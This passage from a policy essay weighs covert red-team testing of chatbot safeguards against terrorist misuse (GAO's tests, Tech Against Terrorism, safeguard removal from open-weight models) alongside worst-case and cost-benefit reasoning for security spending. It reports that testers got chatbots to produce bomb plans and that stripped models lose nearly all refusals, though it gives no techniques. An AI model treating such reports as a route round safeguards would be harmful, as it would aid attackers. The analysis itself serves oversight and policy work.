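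These tests also can't show how often real attackers succeed. That requires counting real cases. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases worldwide in which AI gave practical help with a plot or attack. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, though a link doesn't mean the attack would have failed without AI. Apart from one extremist chatbot, its researchers found no sign that extremist groups use stripped models.

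The most important question GAO left open is whether a real user would have been caught. Some platforms suspended the investigators' accounts, so their activity had been noticed. The finished bomb plans contained the target, means and timing that OpenAI once looked for before telling the police, although the chatbots had supplied those details. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has said it made more than 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A company's safeguards did much better than the headlines implied if it would have reported the investigators halfway through, but only about as well as in the Tumbler Ridge case if it would just have closed the account.

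A company or an auditor could test this directly, and the results would be far more useful than another set of alarming answers. As in CISA's exercises, a few trusted people at the company would know about the test, partly to prevent a police raid on an auditor's home. The testers would record when the system flagged them, whether a reviewer escalated the case, whether the company recognized them when they returned with a new account, and whether it decided to call the police.

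### What the older tests had that AI tests lack

Five features were common among the security tests that did the most good, though no test had all of them: a stated attacker, surprise, independence from the people under test, repetition, and a duty to fix the problems found. The FAA's red team lost its surprise and independence, and nobody had to act on its findings, which is roughly why it achieved so little. The nuclear exercises lack surprise but partly make up for it with the other four features.

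| Test | Stated attacker | Surprise | Independence | Repetition | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant exercises | Design basis threat | No | Partly | At least every three years | Yes |
| GAO's chatbot tests | Loosely: a user with common techniques | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tech Against Terrorism | No, only a list of misuses | Yes | Yes | Twice in 2026 | No |
| White House framework | Mostly cyber | No | Yes | For new models whose makers agree | No |
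| Companies' own tests | Varies | Rarely | No | Yes | Company decides |

AI has no design basis threat, meaning a description of the attacker that defenses must be able to stop. Companies say their safeguards are strong without specifying against whom, so the same failure can be described as disastrous or trivial. A company could claim that its safeguards on biological weapons will hold for 100 hours against a chemistry graduate with ten accounts and $10,000 (the numbers are illustrative). Outsiders could then test the claim and argue about whether it is ambitious enough. But if companies write the description themselves, they will be tempted to choose an attacker they can already stop, as GAO suspected of the nuclear industry.

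Governments are the obvious independent testers, but so far their testing covers only part of the problem. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the White House's voluntary framework would let officials test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it leaves out open-weight models. Existing agreements between American developers and the government cover cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. *Guardrails Under Test* objects that nobody plans to test systematically how models respond to someone who wants help with terrorism as such. The complaint is fair, although Tech Against Terrorism would be an obvious candidate for the work. Biology and cybersecurity are reasonable places to start, because they are where AI could add the most to what attackers can already do.

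Government red teams can be neglected too. Officials held an AI red-teaming exercise under the Biden administration but never published the report, and one participant suspects this was because of political resistance to some of its subject matter, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The case resembles Dzakovic's. A company can ban testers outside government for breaking its rules, just as it would ban an attacker. In 2024, hundreds of researchers signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing, a promise many software companies already make to people who report security flaws.

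Repeating tests matters more for AI than for a nuclear plant because the models keep changing. By the time GAO published its results, seven months after it ran the tests, the companies had updated their models. The NRC's three-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. Tech Against Terrorism's approach takes few enough resources to rerun on every major release, and a slower covert test once or twice a year could check the monitoring staff, who change less often than the models.

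Nobody is required to fix the failures that any of these tests find. When GAO examines a federal agency, it usually makes recommendations, and the agency must tell Congress what it will do about them. AI companies have no such obligation. Most of them probably fix failures that become public, to protect their reputations. But they may fix only the specific failure, just as TSA could train screeners to find one fake bomb, and nobody outside the company would know without a second covert test.

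Testers must examine open-weight models before the weights are released, while a fix is still possible, and they should try removing the safeguards first. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's test with its safeguards in place and about 3 without them. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the hosted version of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights on July 27, 2026. They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build cyberattacks. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that nobody outside the company knows how the model behaves with its safeguards removed, and estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks.

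## Worst-case reasoning and how much protection to buy

A covert test can show that a defense fails, but not how much a government or company should spend on fixing it. That depends partly on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows for the worst attacks. After September 11, some American officials tried to make such decisions without knowing the likelihood.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard a briefing about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met al-Qaida's leaders. According to the account the journalist Ron Suskind gave in a PBS interview about his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that even if there was only a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty".

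The government was expecting a second wave of attacks at the time, and the rule let officials act without waiting for proof. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron called the rule a liberating method because it cuts through endless arguments about evidence. The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* criticizes it for the same reason, saying that it separates analysis from action and lets officials act on mere suspicion.

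The rule has some merit. If a nuclear bomb in Manhattan would cost $5 trillion, a 1% chance of one is an expected loss of $50 billion, which a government should do a great deal to avoid. ABC News' *Who's Counting* points out that a chance below 1% can also justify action. But treating the bomb as certain overstates the problem a hundredfold, because it counts the expected loss as $5 trillion instead of $50 billion.

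Treating a 1% chance of an attack as a certainty also leaves officials unable to rank threats. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack and a 40% chance of one both count as certain, so the rule gives officials no reason to spend more on the second. They also can't tell when to stop adding protection. If a program cuts the chance of an attack from 4% to 2%, the attack still counts as certain, and the next program is as urgent as the first. The rule can even require opposite actions. A developer would have to withhold an AI model if there were a 1% chance that terrorists would misuse it, and release the same model if there were a 1% chance that hospitals would be hacked because they lacked it.

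Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observed that the Bush administration had not reacted to every one-percent threat in this way, which would have been impossible. Officials must have chosen among the threats on some other basis, which the rule spared them from explaining. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* argues that such reasoning tends to support whatever people already believed. The attitude has persisted since the Bush administration, as the phrase "no-fail mission" in the May 2026 US strategy shows.

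### Why attackers are not like floods

The usual alternative is a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attacks, vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. If a port has a 2% chance of being attacked each year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a success would cost $10 billion, the risk is their product, $100 million a year. A fence that halves the vulnerability saves $50 million a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that per year.

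Engineers have used this kind of calculation for floods since the nineteenth century. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted the formula but sometimes added its terms instead of multiplying them. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, describe a scheme that gave a target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequence and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80, while a less important one that terrorists were sure to attack might score 60.

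DHS made a much more elaborate attempt in 2006, when it ranked 28 biological agents by risk. It used experts' estimates of the probability of each choice terrorists might make, such as the pathogen and the target, and computer models of the casualties. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by outside scientists, found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Its most important criticism was that the assessment treated terrorists like a natural hazard.

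Five members of the review committee explained this in a separate article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Unlike an earthquake, terrorists choose the target and weapon that suit them best. The committee therefore wanted the model to calculate the attacker's choice instead of taking an expert's guess as an input. The article adds that the DHS method would have dismissed September 11, because experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapon.

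That example isn't quite fair, because dividing one threat into a thousand combinations of target and weapon makes each combination look negligible, even though together they add up to the original threat. The stronger argument is that attackers may switch to another target when a government protects the most likely one, which fixed probabilities don't account for.

In its reply, DHS (2008) said that its experts had taken terrorists' reasoning into account in their estimates. It also objected that the committee's models assumed an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most damage, which turns the exercise into worst-case planning. Even the US government can't reliably predict the effects of a biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo's repeated spraying of a harmless liquid around Tokyo is good evidence for this objection. But AI could weaken the objection by helping attackers compare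 their options.

How much attackers know matters even if the defender's estimates are right. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a group can choose between two attacks, each of which could kill a million people. Attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B has a 60% chance. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

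| Expected lives saved | Protect against B only | Protect against both |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't learn more beforehand | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| The attacker can find out whether B will work | 540,000 | 576,000 |

In the first row, the attacker picks B. In the second, the attacker switches to A if B doesn't work, so the defender should spread the protection. People who misuse AI are usually in the second position, because they can try a request on several models and see which one helps. This favors decent safeguards on every capable model over excellent ones on the model that attackers seem most likely to use.

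The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that the formula was suitable for organizing thinking about terrorism but not adequate for calculating the risk. DHS continued to use it. By then, budgets, grant rules and reporting forms all depended on it, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010).

### The break-even test

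John Mueller, who had put a terrorist group's chance of building and using a nuclear bomb at less than one in a million, and the engineer Mark Stewart proposed a way around the missing probability. They ask how often attacks would have to happen for a security measure to be worth its cost:

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk by 10%. If an attack would cost $5 billion, the measure saves an average of $500 million per attack, so it pays for itself only if at least two attacks a year would otherwise occur. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the measure saves an average of $1 trillion per pandemic, so it pays for itself even if only one would otherwise occur every thousand years.

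Mueller and Stewart applied the test to the whole increase in American homeland security spending after 2001, about $75 billion a year by 2009. They assumed, generously, that it had removed 45% of the risk. The table compares their results with the smaller measure. (The pandemic row is an addition to their list.)

| Loss from one attack | $1 billion a year, 10% less risk | $75 billion a year, 45% less risk |
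|---|---|---|
| $100 million (car bomb in Times Square) | 100 a year | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion (London bombings of 2005, at most) | 2 a year | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11, with indirect costs) | 1 in 20 years | about 1 a year |
| $5 trillion (nuclear bomb in Manhattan) | 1 in 500 years | 1 in 30 years |
| $10 trillion (pandemic) | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 60 years |

The test is very informative for the small attacks in the upper rows. Nobody thinks America would have suffered more than four car bombings a day without the extra spending, so preventing them can't justify it. In the lower rows, the answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The $1 billion measure returns $10 for every dollar if a pandemic attack would happen once in 100 years, but only ten cents if it would happen once in 10,000 years. A few decades without an attack wouldn't show which rate is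 closer to the truth, since they would be unsurprising in either case.

Mueller and Stewart think the burden of proof lies with people who predict attacks far worse than past ones. Terrorism outside war zones killed only a few hundred people a year in the decade after 2001, and they saw no sign that terrorists were becoming more destructive. They also cite insurers, whose 2009 premiums implied that a typical large property had less than a one in 30,000 chance per year of being attacked. The government's promise to share the insurers' largest losses weakens this evidence. Their best argument is that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing one, not on guarding thousands of ordinary buildings.

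Defenders of worst-case reasoning argue that rare events can account for most of the harm, so an average taken from quiet years will be much too low. An estimate of the harm from respiratory pandemics based on the years 1970 to 2019 would have missed almost all of it. This is a good reason to distrust the record, but it doesn't provide a better estimate, and the same argument could be made about any disaster people can imagine.

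When the probability is unknown, the test can still rank measures against the same threat, because the probability is the same for all of them. For example, Stewart and Mueller, in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, considered cutting the air marshal program by three quarters, to $300 million a year. In exchange, every American airliner would get a second barrier to protect the cockpit, at $13.5 million a year, and the budget for arming pilots would double to $44 million. An analyst can judge whether this trade makes hijacking harder without knowing how many people want to hijack planes.

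The test also shows when to stop spending. If a second $1 billion would cut the risk of the pandemic by only another 1%, it would pay off only if there would otherwise be at least one attack every 100 years, ten times the rate needed to justify the first $1 billion. Under the one percent doctrine, both investments would be equally necessary.

### WMD, cyber Pearl Harbor and the failure of imagination

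The popular term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) made it harder to think about probabilities and consequences because it covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which have little in common. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway, while ordinary bombs on trains in Madrid killed 192. A nuclear bomb could kill hundreds of thousands, and a contagious virus could spread worldwide. American law defines the term even more broadly, and prosecutors applied it in 2013 to the pressure-cooker bombs used at the Boston Marathon.

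The category "weapons of mass destruction" is so broad that people can't agree on whether a forecast about it came true. In 1996 the terrorism scholar Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorist groups "almost certainly" would use such weapons in the foreseeable future. Mueller and Stewart count this as a failed prediction, but someone mailed anthrax in 2001, and the Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria. Those attacks bear out Laqueur's forecast if the type of weapon is the test, but not if the weapons had to cause mass destruction.

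AI policy has a similar category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which is convenient for sorting requests to a chatbot but a poor guide to where safeguards matter most. Someone who has learned how to build a nuclear bomb still can't get the uranium easily, because it is scarce. Knowledge and practical skill are a larger part of the obstacle to making biological weapons, and the possible damage is much greater than with chemical weapons.

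The phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" misled people about the form an attack would take. Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, used it in October 2012 to warn of an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Hackers have since cut the power in parts of Ukraine for a few hours, and NotPetya did $10 billion in damage, but America has had no sudden, crippling attack. Most of the harm has come from spying and from thousands of crimes against companies, hospitals and towns. A government preparing for one enormous attack by a foreign military would have neglected the ransomware gangs. The forecast had no date, so it could still come true, and AI agents make it somewhat more plausible than it was in 2012.

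Before the 9/11 attacks, officials had many scenarios to consider and too little reason to single out an attack by plane. The 9/11 Commission called the most important failure one of imagination, but people had already imagined something very similar. In 1995 the Philippine police learned from a captured plotter of an idea to crash a plane into CIA headquarters, and Tom Clancy had published a novel in which a pilot flies an airliner into the Capitol.

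The National Research Council warned in 2010 that too many speculative attacks could disrupt planning instead of helping it, so the obvious remedy for a lack of imagination, a longer list of scenarios, could do harm. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American intelligence official told Congress in 2006 that focusing on technology alone led people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". An AI model can now produce a thousand such scenarios in an afternoon, so defenders need help deciding which ones justify spending.

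### How capability thresholds treat probability

AI companies decide when to strengthen their safeguards largely through capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 framework, for instance, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use CBRN weapons. OpenAI's framework had a similar threshold for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats.

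In terms of the risk formula, these thresholds measure part of vulnerability, assume a terrible consequence and leave out threat. The required safeguards are the same whether ten people or ten thousand want to start a pandemic. Companies have a sensible reason for leaving out threat, since they can test their models but can't count the world's would-be mass murderers. But as a result, a model can cross a threshold without anyone having shown that the risk is large.

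Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CBRN threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, complains that worst-case thinking forces people to prove that a nightmare is impossible. Adding safeguards because a danger can't be ruled out can look like the same mistake.

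Whether it is a mistake to plan for the worst case depends on the cost of the protection. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million a year and cut the risk of a $10 trillion pandemic by 10%. They break even if the attack would otherwise happen once in 20,000 years. If attackers can easily switch to another model, so that the safeguards remove only 1% of the risk, they break even at one attack in 2,000 years, which may still be worthwhile. Withholding the model altogether might cost its users and developer $10 billion a year. Even if that cut the risk by the full 10%, it would break even only at one attack in 100 years. The same weak evidence can therefore justify a safeguard such as a filter but not withholding the model.

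The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the risk formula, because companies that sign it agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of the most serious risks from their most advanced models. But they may express the estimates in words, such as "unlikely" or "moderate", and they must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, while including probability is optional. Mueller and Stewart found that DHS likewise described the likelihood of attacks with words such as "high", "imminent" and "dynamic". Nobody can use such words in a calculation or check later whether they were right. Even a wide numerical range, such as between one in 100 and one in 10,000 a year, would be more useful to regulators, because they could see which measures are worthwhile across the whole range.

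### Does catastrophe crowd out fraud?

In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI, much of it from fraud. A $10 trillion pandemic that happened once in 1,000 years would cost $10 billion a year on average. The two problems are therefore about the same size, although AI is responsible for only part of each. A $1 billion program that prevented a tenth of the reported losses would save $1.66 billion a year, and officials could check within a couple of years whether it was working.

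After 2001, attention to rare attacks crowded out attention to ordinary crime. Mueller and Stewart report that federal spending on counterterrorism rose enormously while spending on protection against fraud and violent crime did not. They also suggest that the Department of Homeland Security might have prevented some of the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 if it had been less preoccupied with terrorism.

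The evidence of crowding out is more mixed for AI. Fraud isn't among the risks that the EU code requires every signatory to assess, and the most demanding company safeguards are for biology, cyberattacks and models that escape control. But the companies also ban scammers and publish reports on them. Fraud seems more neglected in testing. Outsiders have measured many times whether chatbots will explain a weapon, but much less often how much they increase a fraudster's earnings.

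Governments also have good reason to spend disproportionately on preventing catastrophes. Banks and phone companies lose money or customers when fraud rises, so they have some reason to fight it themselves. Any one company would bear only a small fraction of the cost of a pandemic, so almost none will pay to prevent one. This doesn't justify leaving fraud victims to the banks, which often refuse to refund people who were tricked into sending money.

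### Resilience and the case against waiting

If people can't agree on how likely an attack is, it makes sense to look for protection that is worth buying anyway. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization built partly around this idea. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on keeping AI from attackers or on training it to behave well. They call resilience "the most neglected component today". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case against relying mostly on controls over what models can do and who can use them.

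The break-even test strongly supports this argument in biology. Suppose $1 billion a year spent on vaccine factories and disease monitoring would cut the damage from any pandemic by 10%. Natural pandemics as bad as COVID-19 seem to happen about once a century, and at that rate the spending would save $10 billion a year, ten times its cost, even if no terrorist ever attacks. DNA screening and filters on AI models have no such second use, so the case for them depends on the disputed probability of an attack. Like vaccine factories, backups that let a hospital recover from ransomware are useful even without an attack, such as after a fire or a failed update.

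The argument is weaker on timing. Kapoor and colleagues hold that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how safety concerns have held back AI in high-stakes work such as medicine. However, a ransomware gang doesn't need safety approval or have to wait for a training department. Slow institutions therefore hold back defenders more than attackers, and resilience depends on those institutions. This is a reason to start building resilience early and to keep restrictions on models while the slower defenses are being built.

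After scientists recently used AI to produce new viruses, Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* for starting now on layered defenses, so that they are in place before AI-enabled biological weapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". On this view, waiting for proof is also risky, because the proof might be an attack.

A simple calculation supports her. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI makes little difference and a pandemic attack would happen once in 10,000 years, and a 10% chance that AI makes a big difference and an attack would happen once in 100 years. The average rate is slightly more than one attack per 1,000 years, so the $1 billion measure from the table is just worth buying, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. People buy fire insurance for the same reason. Unlike the one percent doctrine, this calculation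 changes with the evidence, so if the 10% fell to 5%, the measure would no longer be worth its price.

It also shows why research is valuable. A laboratory trial large enough to show which of the two cases is true would cost far less than $1 billion a year, and the answer could save either the money or a great many lives. Meanwhile, governments should be more willing to take precautions they can reverse, because a company can loosen a filter or release a model later but can't recall published weights.

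The objection is that governments rarely reverse precautions. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, points out that a politician who supports more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. Lawmakers could partly fix this by deciding in advance what evidence would end a measure. For example, a rule that restricts what AI models may say about virology could expire unless trials with each new generation of models find that novices with AI complete laboratory work more often than novices without it.
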